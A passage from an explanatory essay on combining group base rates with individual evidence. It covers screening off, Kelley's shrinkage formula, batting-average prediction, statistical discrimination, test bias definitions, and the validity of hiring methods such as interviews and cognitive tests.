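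Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018) studied how people handle a sign like this in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*. Participants imagined a man and a woman at one hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. At first, they gave the man a 69% chance of being the doctor on average, and the woman 30%. Those who then read that the man had performed surgery put his chance at 86%, while those who read the same about the woman put hers at 78%. A gap is correct here, because nurses perform some minor surgery, such as removing skin cancers. Yet in another of their studies, 93% of participants said that a man and a woman who had both performed surgery were *equally* likely to be doctors, which would be right if only doctors performed surgery. People can therefore err either by still relying on the group when they know the fact or by ignoring the group when they have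 only a sign.

An imperfect score can still make the group irrelevant if the outcome depends on the score and not on the ability behind it. Suppose that everyone who gets at least 70 marks in a driving theory test receives a certificate. Someone who knows a candidate's mark can tell whether she will get the certificate without knowing her group, however badly the test measures knowledge of the road. But the mark is only a sign of whether she drives safely, and the usual correction is to move it part of the way towards the group average.

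The group may also affect the outcome in ways that do not go through T. If the charity's organisers slightly prefer men, and invite 90% of male doctors but only 80% of female ones, then knowing that someone is a doctor still leaves a difference of 10 points between the sexes. Women's overall rate falls to 31%, and the gap between the sexes grows from 32 points to 35. Atkinson and Peijnenburg divide such a gap into parts with an identity adapted from the philosopher Tomoji Shogenji. With equal numbers of men and women, the charity invites 87% of all doctors and 10% of nurses, so profession accounts for 0.4 × 0.77, or about 31 points. The organisers' preference among doctors accounts for the other 4. Screening off is therefore a matter of degree. A small effect that bypasses T may not matter, but a large one does. Two patients aged 40 and 75 with the same blood pressure have very different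 chances of living another ten years, because age affects survival in many ways besides blood pressure.

The same score can also mean different things in different groups, as when scheme A drills its students for the strong test. If 30% of its graduates who are not capable then pass, compared with 10% elsewhere, a pass from scheme A has a likelihood ratio of 3 instead of 9. Even if half of each scheme's graduates were capable, a passer from scheme A would be 75% likely to be capable, compared with 90% for one from scheme B. Scores can also be biased against the people tested, as a low score on a written reasoning test in English probably is for someone who began learning the language last year. One remedy is to estimate the likelihood ratio separately for each group. In the surgery study, Cao and colleagues did this by asking how common surgery is among male doctors and male nurses, or among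 female doctors and female nurses. The median ratios were 2.0 for men and 2.7 for women, a difference that could be due to chance.

Finally, the outcome may depend on events that have not happened yet. Suppose two sprinters run 100 metres in the same time today, but one is 18 and the other 33. Today's time makes their ages nearly irrelevant to a race this afternoon, but not to a race in three years, because the younger one will probably improve and the older one will probably slow down. Later events make the group relevant only when they differ between groups. An equal risk of career-ending injury makes both forecasts less certain but gives no reason to consider the runners' ages.

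We can test whether a fact makes the group irrelevant by comparing the outcomes of people who share the fact but belong to different groups. This takes a lot of data. Suppose that the charity's records cover 100 male and 100 female doctors, and that it invited 90 of the men and 80 of the women. Chance typically shifts the difference between two such rates by about 5 percentage points, so the 10-point gap suggests that sex made a difference but could still be luck. With only 25 doctors of each sex, a real gap of that size would often go unnoticed, and the charity could wrongly conclude that its invitations depended on profession alone.

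Other observations make the group *more* informative. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* gives the example of two dice. Seeing one die doesn't help you predict the other until you learn that they add up to 7, and then a 6 on one means a 1 on the other. Similarly, once we know that the firm that distrusted scheme A hired someone, we can infer from that person's scheme how many tests they had to pass.

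### Arguments and the people who make them

Yudkowsky's essay is mainly about whether to trust a claim because of who makes it. In its example, Barry is a famous geologist and Charles is a teenage delinquent. If each makes a surprising statement about rocks without support, it is sensible to think Barry's is much more likely to be true. But if both then give full, equally good technical cases and the references check out, Barry's fame should count for very little.

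Yudkowsky draws this as a chain from the truth of a claim, to the quality of the arguments for it, to what experts believe. True claims tend to have good arguments, and experts tend to be persuaded by them. The quality of the argument is therefore in the position that profession occupied in the charity example, and it screens off the expert's opinion from the truth:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

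Here the question is about the first link in the chain and the link to ignore is the last, so the order is reversed. This makes no difference because screening off works in both directions.

Until someone has heard the argument, an expert's opinion is evidence because it suggests that a good argument exists, which in turn suggests that the claim is true. This two-step inference can fail, as the philosopher Branden Fitelson has argued. Roche shows in *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off* that it is sound if the expert's opinion gives no further evidence about the claim once we know whether a good argument exists.

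Yudkowsky thinks authority always matters a little. A leading expert is more likely to know of evidence against a claim, so the expert's opinion carries information that is missing from the argument. This is another route from the truth to the expert's opinion, like the organisers' preference in the charity example. Judging how strong a step in an argument is can also take decades of experience, so a less experienced listener can judge it only imperfectly. Yudkowsky therefore gives slightly more credit to a statement about probability by the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement by Yudkowsky. But Yudkowsky, who once found a small mistake in a book by Jaynes, adds that a good argument easily outweighs this difference.

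All this assumes that the listener can follow the argument. To someone who can't, a technical case is "just impressive noises", and the speaker's credentials are still the better guide. An employer who can't read code is in much the same position when watching a candidate program. The relevant fact is on the screen, but the employer has not really observed it, so the candidate's training record is as informative as before.

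## Combining an imperfect observation with the group average

A test score, an interview rating or a month's sales figures usually reflect ability only in part, because luck, nerves and the choice of questions affect them too. Someone who scores far above the average of their group has probably been lucky as well as able, so the best estimate of their ability lies somewhere between their own score and the group's average. In 1927 the American psychologist Truman Kelley published a formula for it:

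estimate = ρ × score + (1 − ρ) × group mean

ρ (rho) is the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than measurement error. The estimate is the person's own score when ρ is 1 and the group mean when ρ is 0, because the scores then reflect only measurement error. Statisticians use the term shrinkage for adjusting a score toward the group mean.

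### Where the formula comes from

Kelley's formula is Bayes' rule for scores on a scale, under two assumptions. Abilities in the group follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation τ (the usual measure of spread). Each score is the person's ability plus an error, and the errors follow another bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, whatever the person's ability. The variance of the scores, which is the square of their standard deviation, is then τ² + σ². Only τ² comes from real differences, so

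ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Before the test, the probability of an ability t is proportional to exp(−(t − μ)² / 2τ²). Someone with that ability gets the score x with a probability proportional to exp(−(x − t)² / 2σ²). Bayes' rule multiplies the two, which means adding the exponents. The sum is a quadratic in t, so the result is again a bell curve, and its peak is where the derivative of the sum is zero:

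(t − μ) / τ² = (x − t) / σ²

Solving for t gives (τ²x + σ²μ) / (τ² + σ²), which is ρx + (1 − ρ)μ. The mean of a bell curve is at its peak, so this is the person's expected ability given both the score and the group. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of τ√(1 − ρ). If abilities don't follow a bell curve, the formula still gives the best straight-line prediction of ability from scores, although a curved one might do better.

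Averaging n tests with independent errors divides the error variance by n, which raises the reliability from ρ to nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

### Two people with the same score

Suppose the average ability is 50 in one group and 60 in another, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. One person from each group scores 65 on a test whose errors also have a standard deviation of 10, so its reliability is 0.5. The estimated ability is 57.5 for the person from the first group and 62.5 for the person from the second. The table shows how these estimates change if the two people take more tests of the same kind and still average 65.

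| Tests taken | Reliability | Estimate, lower group | Estimate, higher group | Chance that the person from the lower group is abler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 50 | 60 | 24% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57.5 | 62.5 | 31% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 62 | 64 | 38% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 41% |

After one test, each estimate is uncertain by about 7 points. The difference between the two abilities therefore averages 5 points, with a standard deviation of 10, and the person from the lower group is the more able one 31% of the time. An employer who always breaks such ties by group will be wrong in almost a third of cases, though less often than one who tosses a coin. After nine tests the tie-break is right only 59% of the time, but the choice also matters less because the two estimates are one point apart.

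To get the same estimate as someone from the higher group, a person from the lower group has to score higher by the gap between the group means multiplied by (1 − ρ) / ρ. With one test that is 10 points, so a 75 from the lower group gives the same estimate as a 65 from the higher one. With four tests it is 2.5 points, and with nine about 1.

Shrinkage also raises low scores. A member of the higher group who scores 40 on one test gets an estimate of 50, because a score that far below the group's average probably involved some bad luck.

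Shrinking scores towards separate group means can change how people rank, unlike shrinking them all towards a single mean. Brennan (2012) points out in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory* that each person then has as many estimates as groups they belong to. Kelley's formula therefore doesn't solve the reference class problem, though the choice of group matters less as the test becomes more reliable.

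Brennan also notes that the estimates are statistically biased. Take someone from the lower group whose ability really is 70. Over many tests her raw scores would average 70, but an assessor who shrank each one would on average put her at 60. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the assessor knows only her score, not her ability. Among people in her group who score 70 on one test, the average ability is 60, so taking their scores at face value overrates most of them. Across the whole group, shrinkage cuts the typical error from 10 points to about 7. Brennan thinks this improvement has a substantial drawback and warns against mixing raw and shrunken scores.

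A common mistake is to shrink each score toward the group mean before averaging. Suppose an assessor shrinks each of four scores of 65 to 57.5 and then averages them. The result is still 57.5, although the correct estimate after four tests is 62. The assessor has counted the group mean four times. The right procedure is to average the raw scores and shrink the average once.

The reliability in the formula must also be the test's reliability among the people being assessed. If earlier selection has narrowed the group's standard deviation in ability to 5, the same test, with the same errors, has a reliability of 0.2 instead of 0.5. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts make this point about the SAT, an American college admissions test, in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*. The SAT often has a reliability above 0.9 in the general population, but students tend to apply to colleges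 that suit their scores, so its reliability among applicants to any one college may be much lower.

### Batting averages

Baseball is a good test of whether shrinkage improves predictions, because the predictions can be checked against later results. A player's batting average is the share of official turns at bat, called at-bats, that end in a hit. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) predicted the averages of 18 major-league players for the rest of the 1970 season after each had batted 45 times.

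The players' early averages ran from .156 to .400, with a mean of .265. Over 45 at-bats, luck alone would give equally good players a standard deviation of about .066. The actual standard deviation was about .070, so very little of the variation came from real differences in ability. Efron and Morris used this comparison to estimate how much weight to give a player's own record. They got 0.21, which is in effect the reliability of an average over 45 at-bats.

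The total squared error was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the shrunken ones, measured on a transformed scale that made the effect of luck equal for every player. For 15 of the 18 players, the shrunken average was closer to their later average. Thurman Munson, for example, had hit .178, and shrinkage raised his estimate to .244. He hit .316 from then on.

Most of the improvement came from using the group average. Predicting that average for all 18 players would have given a total error of about 5.7, and also using each player's own record reduced the error by less than one point.

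Roberto Clemente was one of the three players for whom shrinkage did worse. He had hit .400, shrinkage put him at .290, and he hit .346 for the rest of the season. Efron and Morris had included him because he was an unusually good hitter. Shrinking several estimates at once reduces their expected total error, but it can greatly increase the expected error for one unusual member, in this case to as much as 4.6 times that of the raw average. To protect such players, Efron and Morris tried limiting how far an estimate could move from the player's own record. A loose limit put Clemente at .334 and reduced the total error to about 4.5, but made the prediction for Munson worse.

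Anyone in 1970 could see without a formula that .290 was too low for Clemente, who had been hitting well for years. A forecaster who used his earlier seasons as further evidence would have shrunk his average towards a much higher figure.

Eighteen players is a small sample. *In-Season Prediction of Batting Averages* (Brown, 2008) repeated the exercise with 567 players from the 2005 season, using the first three months to predict the last three. With the luck in the later results removed and the error of the raw averages set at 100, predicting the overall mean for everybody gave an error of 85. The best shrinkage methods had errors of 51 to 53, while two standard ones had errors of about 90. Those two assume that the length of a player's record is unrelated to his ability, but managers give better hitters more turns, so a short record is a sign of a weaker hitter.

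The choice of group mattered even more. Pitchers, whom teams don't choose for their batting, hit .153 in the first half of the season, compared with .255 for everyone else. When Brown treated the two groups separately, predicting the group's average for each player gave an error of 38 for the other players and 13 for the pitchers, again with the error of the raw averages set at 100. Shrinkage did not do meaningfully better. Individual records began to help only when they were longer. With one month of data, the group average was the best prediction, but with five months, the non-pitchers' raw averages were almost as accurate as the group average, and some shrinkage methods were noticeably better than either.

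Professional players are much more alike than ordinary job applicants because teams have already removed players who can't hit, so the group average deserves more weight when judging one player. In a mixed pool of applicants, 45 attempts at a task would probably distinguish between people far better.

### Equal scores and later results

When groups differ in average ability, Kelley's formula implies that among people with the same score, those from the higher-scoring group should do better later on average, because less of their score was due to luck. The statistician Howard Wainer called this Kelley's paradox.

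Data on American medical students provide one check. In *Two Statistical Paradoxes in the Interpretation of Group Differences*, Wainer and Brown (2004) compared the results of black and white students on the Medical College Admission Test (MCAT), last taken between 1993 and 1995, with their results on the first part of the licensing exam, usually taken after two years of medical school. On the biology part of the MCAT, 40% of white test-takers scored 10 or more, compared with 8% of black test-takers. Wainer and Brown drew a random sample of 200 black and 200 white students who had taken both exams and ranked all 400 on each. White students ranked about 9 places higher on the licensing exam than their MCAT results predicted, and black students about 9 places lower.

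The difference is in the direction that the formula predicts, but measurement error is not the only possible reason for it. The statistician Alan Zaslavsky has objected to this use of the formula because people who have passed a selection may no longer resemble the group they came from. Wainer and Brown report that, among applicants who scored 8 on the biology test, medical schools accepted 81% of the black applicants and 34% of the white ones. The white students admitted with an 8 had therefore faced stricter selection on everything else, such as grades, interviews and the other parts of the test, and may have done better on the licensing exam for that reason. The right means for the formula would be those of the admitted students.

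In the invented groups, this correction can remove the difference entirely. Suppose the people selected from the lower group have abilities that average 60 and are as spread out as before. One of them who scores 65 then gets the same estimate as someone from the higher group with the same score.

The medical data measure an average error of prediction. They can't establish why the two groups' results differed, and students' schooling, money or treatment at medical school might also have contributed. They don't establish any particular student's ability either, since two groups whose averages are 18 places apart out of 400 overlap a great deal.

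Researchers have recently studied a similar question about richer and poorer students at elite American colleges. Some critics argue that wealthy families can pay for test preparation. If that inflates their children's scores, poorer students should get better college grades than richer ones with the same score. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) compared students' SAT or ACT scores with their first-year grades at several of the twelve "Ivy-Plus" colleges, meaning the Ivy League, Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford. Students with the same scores got similar grades whether they came from advantaged or disadvantaged high schools, and the same was true when the researchers divided students by family income, parents' education or ethnic group. Where grades differed, the less advantaged students tended to do slightly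 worse. The difference by type of high school could easily be chance, while the one between ethnic groups was statistically significant but not large.

In *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants*, Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025) also found that at Dartmouth, an Ivy League college, test scores predicted first-year grades about equally well for more and less advantaged students. They found no sign that disadvantaged students earned better grades than their scores predicted.

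These results are evidence against the view that the tests underrate poorer students, at least as predictors of first-year grades. They are only a weak test of Kelley's formula, because it predicts a tiny difference. Students with 1600 on the SAT had first-year averages 0.43 points higher, on a four-point scale, than students with 1200. If two groups differ by 100 SAT points in average ability and the test has a reliability of 0.9, the formula predicts a 10-point difference in ability between students from the two groups with equal scores, or about 0.01 of a grade point. At a reliability of 0.8, it would be about 0.02.

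The college studies also face Zaslavsky's objection, since only students who enrolled have college grades. A college that admits someone with a low score has usually seen something else it likes, which may also affect grades. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that it would not distort the comparison between groups if it worked the same way in each.

Admissions officers at these colleges adjust for a student's background, but in the opposite direction from Kelley's formula. According to Sacerdote and colleagues, they treat a 1400 from a small rural school, where three-quarters of the students score below 1200, as a much better sign than the same score from a typical applicant. The Dartmouth data don't support giving that extra credit when forecasting first-year grades. It makes more sense for other purposes, such as judging how much a student has achieved with the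 opportunities available.

### When a test is less reliable for one group

In these examples the test has been equally reliable for everyone. Tests are often more reliable for one group than for another, and then the formula treats the two groups differently even if their average ability is the same.

In 1972 the economist Edmund Phelps published a model of employers who can't observe workers' productivity and estimate it from a test score and the worker's group. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means judging a person by their group's average because information about the individual is incomplete. In one version of the model, the groups have different averages, as in the example of the two people who score 65. In another, the test is a noisier measure for one group. The economists Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain developed the second version in 1977.

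Suppose two groups have the same average ability, 50, and the same standard deviation, 10. A test has a reliability of 0.8 for one group and 0.5 for the other.

| Score | Estimate at reliability 0.8 | Estimate at reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 66 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 34 | 40 |

Estimates for the second group are pulled further towards the average, which hurts its able members and helps its weakest ones. If employers pay each worker according to the estimate, both groups earn the same on average, because these losses and gains cancel out. Aigner and Cain therefore doubted that this mechanism alone could explain a gap in average pay. They showed that a gap appears if employers dislike risk, since an employer is less sure about each worker from the second group.

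Two groups can have the same average pay but different chances of being hired. If the employer hires only people with an estimate above 60, it takes 13% of the first group and 8% of the second, although 16% of each group have a true ability above 60. The gap is wider among highly able people. Someone whose true ability is 70 has a 93% chance of being hired in the first group and a 50% chance in the second. A low cutoff reverses the advantage. If the employer hires everyone with an estimate above 40, it takes 87% of the first group and 92% of the second.

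In *Bayesian Injustice*, Dorst and Salow apply the idea to a graduate programme choosing between 100 applicants from prestigious universities and 100 from ordinary ones. The two groups are equally qualified, but the committee knows the prestigious universities, their courses and the people who write the references, so it judges their students more accurately. In the model, its errors have a standard deviation of 5 points for those students and 10 for the others. The committee admits the ten applicants with the highest estimates, and typically eight of them come from prestigious universities. Of two equally strong applicants, the one from a prestigious university has a 73% chance of admission and the other a 26% chance.

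The committee in this model has no prejudice and makes no mistake in its reasoning, but Dorst and Salow still regard the result as unfair. Whether a selector may act on such estimates is a moral and legal question that can't be answered by arithmetic. The model shows that unequal admission rates alone don't prove prejudice or a difference in ability.

The Dartmouth study found what looks like this mechanism. When the college stopped requiring test scores during the pandemic, 46% of applicants withheld them. Among high-scoring applicants from less advantaged backgrounds, Sacerdote and colleagues estimate that the college admitted 10.2% of those who submitted their scores and 2.9% of those who withheld them. Without scores, admissions officers had to rely on transcripts, and they knew less about what a good grade meant at unfamiliar schools. The two groups may also have differed in other ways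 that explain part of the gap. The researchers could see scores for only about a fifth of the applicants who withheld them, and they had to assume that these were typical.

One remedy is to collect more information about each member of the group that the assessor knows less well. In the example with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, giving each member of the second group four tests would make the estimates equally accurate. An employer who finds a cheap way to do this can also profit by hiring able people whom its competitors have passed over. Employers also learn about the people they hire by watching them work, so they gradually give less weight to the group average, but this doesn't help people who are never hired.

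Unequal reliability can also reverse the order of two observations. Efron and Morris give an example from a study that compared cities' rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection. The city with the highest observed rate was 29% above the rate predicted from its residents' ages, but its sample was small and the standard error was 30 points, so shrinkage reduced the estimate to 3.5% above. Another city was 21% above with a standard error of 4 points, and its estimate fell only to 19%. In the same way, a candidate with one brilliant interview can end up with a lower estimate than a candidate with ten good ones.

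### Equal treatment and unequal errors

Suppose a test is equally reliable for everyone, and people of equal ability have the same chance of getting each score whatever their group. Borsboom and colleagues call this second property measurement invariance, and think it is the best definition of an unbiased test. They prove that such a test will still make errors at different rates for groups that differ in average ability.

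In the example of the groups with means of 50 and 60, suppose a person is capable if their ability is at least 60 and passes if they score at least 60.

| | One test, lower group | One test, higher group | Nine tests, lower group | Nine tests, higher group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable people who pass | 68% | 75% | 84% | 90% |
| People who are not capable and fail | 84% | 75% | 95% | 90% |
| Passers who are capable | 45% | 75% | 78% | 90% |

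After one test, a capable person from the group with the lower average is more likely to fail than a capable person from the group with the higher average. An incapable person is more likely to pass if they come from the higher group. But an employer who checks on those who passed will find more incapable people among those from the lower group, and may wrongly conclude that the test was too lenient towards that group.

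The cause is that a larger share of the lower group's capable members are near the pass mark, where a little bad luck is enough to fail them. Only 14% of them have an ability above 70, compared with 32% of the capable people in the higher group. In either group, someone whose ability is 62 passes 58% of the time, and someone whose ability is 75 passes 93% of the time.

Borsboom and colleagues treat this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup changes or disappears in the combined group. In another case, from Wainer and Brown's data, black test-takers at every level of MCAT score were more likely than white test-takers to go on to take the licensing exam. Overall, they were less likely to take it (23% compared with 27%) because a larger share of them had low scores.

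The example of the two training schemes avoided this complication because capable people had the same pass rate in both. When ability is a matter of degree, capable people's pass rates will usually differ between groups. With one test, a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 4.3 in the lower group and 3 in the higher one, so it is stronger evidence for a member of the lower group. After passing, she is still less likely to be capable than a member of the higher group who passes, because she started from a lower rate.

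Friedman and colleagues use another definition of an unbiased test, under which people with equal scores go on to do equally well. The two definitions generally conflict when groups differ in average ability and the test is imperfect. On one test that treats everyone alike, people who score 65 have an average ability of 57.5 in one group and 62.5 in the other. To make equal scores predict equal ability, the test would have to give members of the lower group 10 points fewer than equally able members of the higher group, which most people would call biased.

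The size of the differences depends on how reliable and how selective the test is. Borsboom and colleagues simulated two groups whose average abilities were one standard deviation apart, and selected either the top 5% or the top 25% of everyone. The share of suitable people who passed differed between the groups by 5 to 10 percentage points. The share of those who passed who were suitable differed by as much as 20 points on the less reliable tests. Increasing reliability quickly reduced this second difference but had little effect on the first until the tests were nearly perfect. In the table, going from one test to nine likewise cuts the gap in the last row from 30 points to 12, but the gap in the first row only from 7 to 6.

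Giving everybody a longer test is expensive, and most of the extra questions would go to people who are clearly above or below the pass mark. Borsboom and colleagues suggest choosing questions that measure most accurately near the pass mark, where nearly all the errors occur. An employer can similarly give a second test only to candidates whose first result was close to the mark.

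## How much interviews, tests and performance records reveal

Asking more questions makes a test score more reliable, but a reliable score can still have little to do with the job. A tape measure gives nearly the same height every time, but height doesn't show who will make a good accountant. Psychologists therefore also report a selection method's validity, which is the correlation between people's scores and their later job performance. It is 0 if the scores are no help and 1 if they predict performance exactly. Validity cannot exceed the square root of the reliability, so an unreliable test has limited validity.

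### Reading a validity figure

If the employer measures both scores and job performance in standard deviations from the average applicant, then

expected performance = validity × score

In structured interviews, every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers by set standards. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports an average validity of 0.42 for these interviews. About 2% of applicants score at least two standard deviations above average. For an applicant exactly two above, the best forecast is job performance 0.84 standard deviations above average. As with Kelley's formula, the forecast is closer to the average than the score is, but the adjustment is larger here because interviews also measure things that matter little in many jobs, such as being at ease with strangers.

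Individuals still vary widely around the forecast, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.42²), or 91% of what it was before the interview. The candidate with the excellent interview has an 18% chance of being worse than the average applicant.

The strong test in the example of the two training schemes was far better than this. Suppose capable people are those who would perform better than the average applicant, and candidates pass an interview by scoring above average. At a validity of 0.42, 64% of capable people pass and so do 36% of the others, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. That is much closer to the invented weak test's ratio of 1.5 than to the strong test's. A test that 90% of capable people pass and 90% of the others fail would need a validity of about 0.95, and no selection method comes near that.

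Validity also determines how much a group average still matters after the interview. Suppose one scheme's graduates perform half a standard deviation better on average than another's, and a candidate from each gets the same interview score. If the scheme is related to the score only through job performance, the forecasts for the two candidates still differ by 1 − validity² of the original gap. For a structured interview this is 82%, or 0.41 standard deviations. The gap would disappear if the interview accurately measured a skill that accounted for the whole performance difference between the schemes.

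### Estimates for common methods

For more than twenty years, most people in the field relied on a 1998 summary by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which Sackett and colleagues revised in 2022. The figures in the last column of the table are based on the assumption that scores and performance both follow bell curves. Tossing a coin would give 50% in that column.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Forecast for a score 2 SD above average | Chance that the higher scorer of two applicants is the better performer |
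|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | +0.84 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | +0.80 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | +0.66 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | +0.62 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | +0.38 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | +0.14 | 52% |

The methods at the top resemble the job most closely. Candidates do part of the work, answer questions about it, or describe how they have handled similar situations. Employers who judge an applicant by years of experience are using a group rate, because they rely on how well people with that much experience usually do. Many employers ask for it in job advertisements, although it is almost useless on average.

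Validity varies widely around these averages from one employer to another. In a 2023 follow-up for practitioners, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues say the figure for structured interviews is better read as "0.42, plus or minus 0.24". In about one setting in ten the validity is below 0.18, so some structured interviews are no better than the average unstructured one. One likely reason is that some firms take shortcuts in designing the interview. An employer who wants to avoid a bad result might prefer a questionnaire about the applicant's past, scored by which answers have gone with good performance. Its average validity is slightly lower, at 0.38, but it falls below 0.26 in only one setting in ten.

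Combining methods helps if they don't all measure the same thing. If a structured interview and a job knowledge test gave unrelated scores, the best combination would have a validity of √(0.42² + 0.40²), or 0.58. If their scores correlated at 0.3, it would be 0.51. Sackett and colleagues calculate that six common methods together reach 0.61. Even then, on the same assumption as before, if two candidates from different groups had equal combined scores, the expected difference between them would be 63% of the gap between the groups.

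### Why the estimates fell

Researchers can compare scores with job performance only for people who got the job. If a firm hires by interview, all its staff did well at the interview, and the narrow range of their scores lowers the correlation between score and performance. If an interview has a validity of 0.42 among applicants and a firm hires the higher-scoring half based on that interview alone, the correlation among the people hired is only about 0.27. Psychologists call this range restriction and have formulas to correct for it. They also correct for errors in the performance ratings, by dividing the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability.

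The 1998 estimate for cognitive tests shows how much these corrections can matter. It came from studies that the US Employment Service ran on its General Aptitude Test Battery, in which the average correlation was 0.28. Correcting for errors in the ratings raised this to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51. The second correction assumed that workers' scores were two-thirds as spread out as applicants' scores.

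Sackett and colleagues accept the formula but think it should not have been used here, because employers had not used the test to hire these workers. Employers had chosen them in some other way, which narrows the range of test scores only to the extent that both methods favour the same people. Different selection methods rarely correlate above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.5, an employer who takes the top 30% of applicants reduces the spread of their test scores by only about 10%. For the spread to fall by a third, employers would have had to be very selective, using a method that correlated with the test at 0.8 or more.

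About 80% of the studies in this field test people who already have the job. Earlier reviewers usually measured range restriction in the minority of studies that tested applicants, then applied the same large correction to every study. Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they lacked good evidence of how much the range had narrowed, because they preferred a small underestimate to a large overestimate.

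Some figures fell for other reasons. The 1998 estimate for work samples relied on a review from 1974, and the new one uses 54 later studies. The old figure for experience came from comparing existing staff who had been in their current job for different lengths of time. An employer choosing between applicants needs to know whether *previous* experience helps, and studies of that question gave a figure of 0.07. For job knowledge, Sackett and colleagues used only tests written for the specific job. Before any correction, these had an average correlation of 0.31 with performance, compared with 0.22 for a set that included tests of irrelevant knowledge.

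### The dispute over cognitive tests

Other psychologists reject the revision, mainly because it lowers the estimate for cognitive tests. They argue that Sackett and colleagues assumed that range restriction was small among current staff when they could have measured it. The range also narrows after hiring, as weak workers leave and strong ones win promotion. In the Employment Service studies, the workers' scores varied much less than those of the working population. The critics also point out that leaving out an uncertain correction makes an estimate too low.

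Sackett, Berry and colleagues estimate in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* (2023) that applicants' scores were only 6% more spread out than workers' scores in a newer set of Employment Service studies, covering about 38,000 people. They also use *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* (2019), in which Salgado and Moscoso went back to hundreds of the original technical reports and found that workers' scores were 77% as spread out as those of the working population, where Hunter had found 67%. Applicants for any one job also vary less than the whole working population, and allowing for this raises the figure to 86%. Applying that figure to the older Employment Service studies would raise the estimate for cognitive tests from 0.32 to somewhere between 0.37 and 0.40, still well below 0.51.

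The critics also point out that studies of applicants and studies of current staff find similar correlations, which would be odd if only the applicant studies had a narrow range of scores. Sackett and colleagues reply that the range depends on whether the employer used the test to hire. They cite a 1984 review in which the average correlation between cognitive tests and performance was 0.34 in studies of current staff, 0.30 in studies that tested people earlier but did not use the scores to select them, and 0.26 where employers had used the scores. This fits their account, though the differences are modest.

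Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, favour a correction whenever the applicant data exist. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, object to the ranking itself. Only some of its figures are corrected for range restriction, so a difference between two methods may come from the corrections. The ranking also sets traits, such as mental ability, beside methods, such as interviews, although an interview may partly measure mental ability. They recommend correcting every method in the same way and reporting how far the results depend on the assumptions. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, answer that most of these complaints are unrelated to their principle of leaving out uncertain corrections. Later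 that year, several of the critics restated their case in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

The objection to the ranking is good when methods have similar estimates, as work samples and cognitive tests do. It is much weaker for comparing structured with unstructured interviews, because both estimates come from the same two reviews and were treated in nearly the same way.

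Using newer data may matter more than the choice of correction. The Employment Service studies behind the 1998 figure are over fifty years old. An analysis of 113 studies from this century put the validity of cognitive tests at 0.23, and a later version with 153 samples put it at 0.22. Sackett, who worked on this analysis, and colleagues suggest that jobs now depend more on teamwork and less on the speed and quality of individual output. Critics find this implausible because work has also become more complex, and they suspect the newer studies are unrepresentative. Sackett and colleagues added more studies to check and found no sign of the bias the critics proposed.

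Nearly all these figures, old and new, depend on supervisors' ratings of performance, which Sackett and colleagues concede may be a flawed standard. If interviewers and supervisors both overrate confident talkers, interviews will seem better than they are at identifying good workers. Ratings also combine ability with effort and cooperation. In research for the US Army in the 1980s, soldiers did set tasks, such as repairing a broken radio, while a trained observer checked each step. People try hard when someone watches them for a short time, so a test like this mostly measures ability. Sackett and colleagues expect cognitive tests to predict such results better than they predict everyday performance. Validity against supervisors' ratings is therefore an imperfect guide for an employer who wants to know whether someone is capable.

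### How far supervisors agree

When a person already has the job, the employer can judge their work directly, usually through a supervisor's rating. One way to check that rating is to compare it with the rating of another supervisor who knows the person's work. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (Zhou et al., 2024) combined 132 samples and found an average correlation of 0.65 between two supervisors' ratings, with 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other staff. If the supervisors' errors are independent, this correlation is the reliability of a single rating.

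Earlier reviews had put the reliability lower, at 0.52 or 0.60, and Sackett and colleagues mostly used 0.60 to correct for errors in the ratings. Using 0.65 would make the correction smaller and lower the estimate for structured interviews from 0.42 to about 0.40.

The formula for averaging several tests also applies to ratings:

| Independent supervisors | Managers | All jobs | Other staff |
|---|---|---|---|
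| 1 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Most of the gain from averaging supervisors' judgements comes from adding the second and third. But supervisors in one workplace rarely judge independently. They talk to each other, read the same earlier reviews, and may share a liking for people who stay late. Their agreement therefore includes shared errors, which averaging does not remove.

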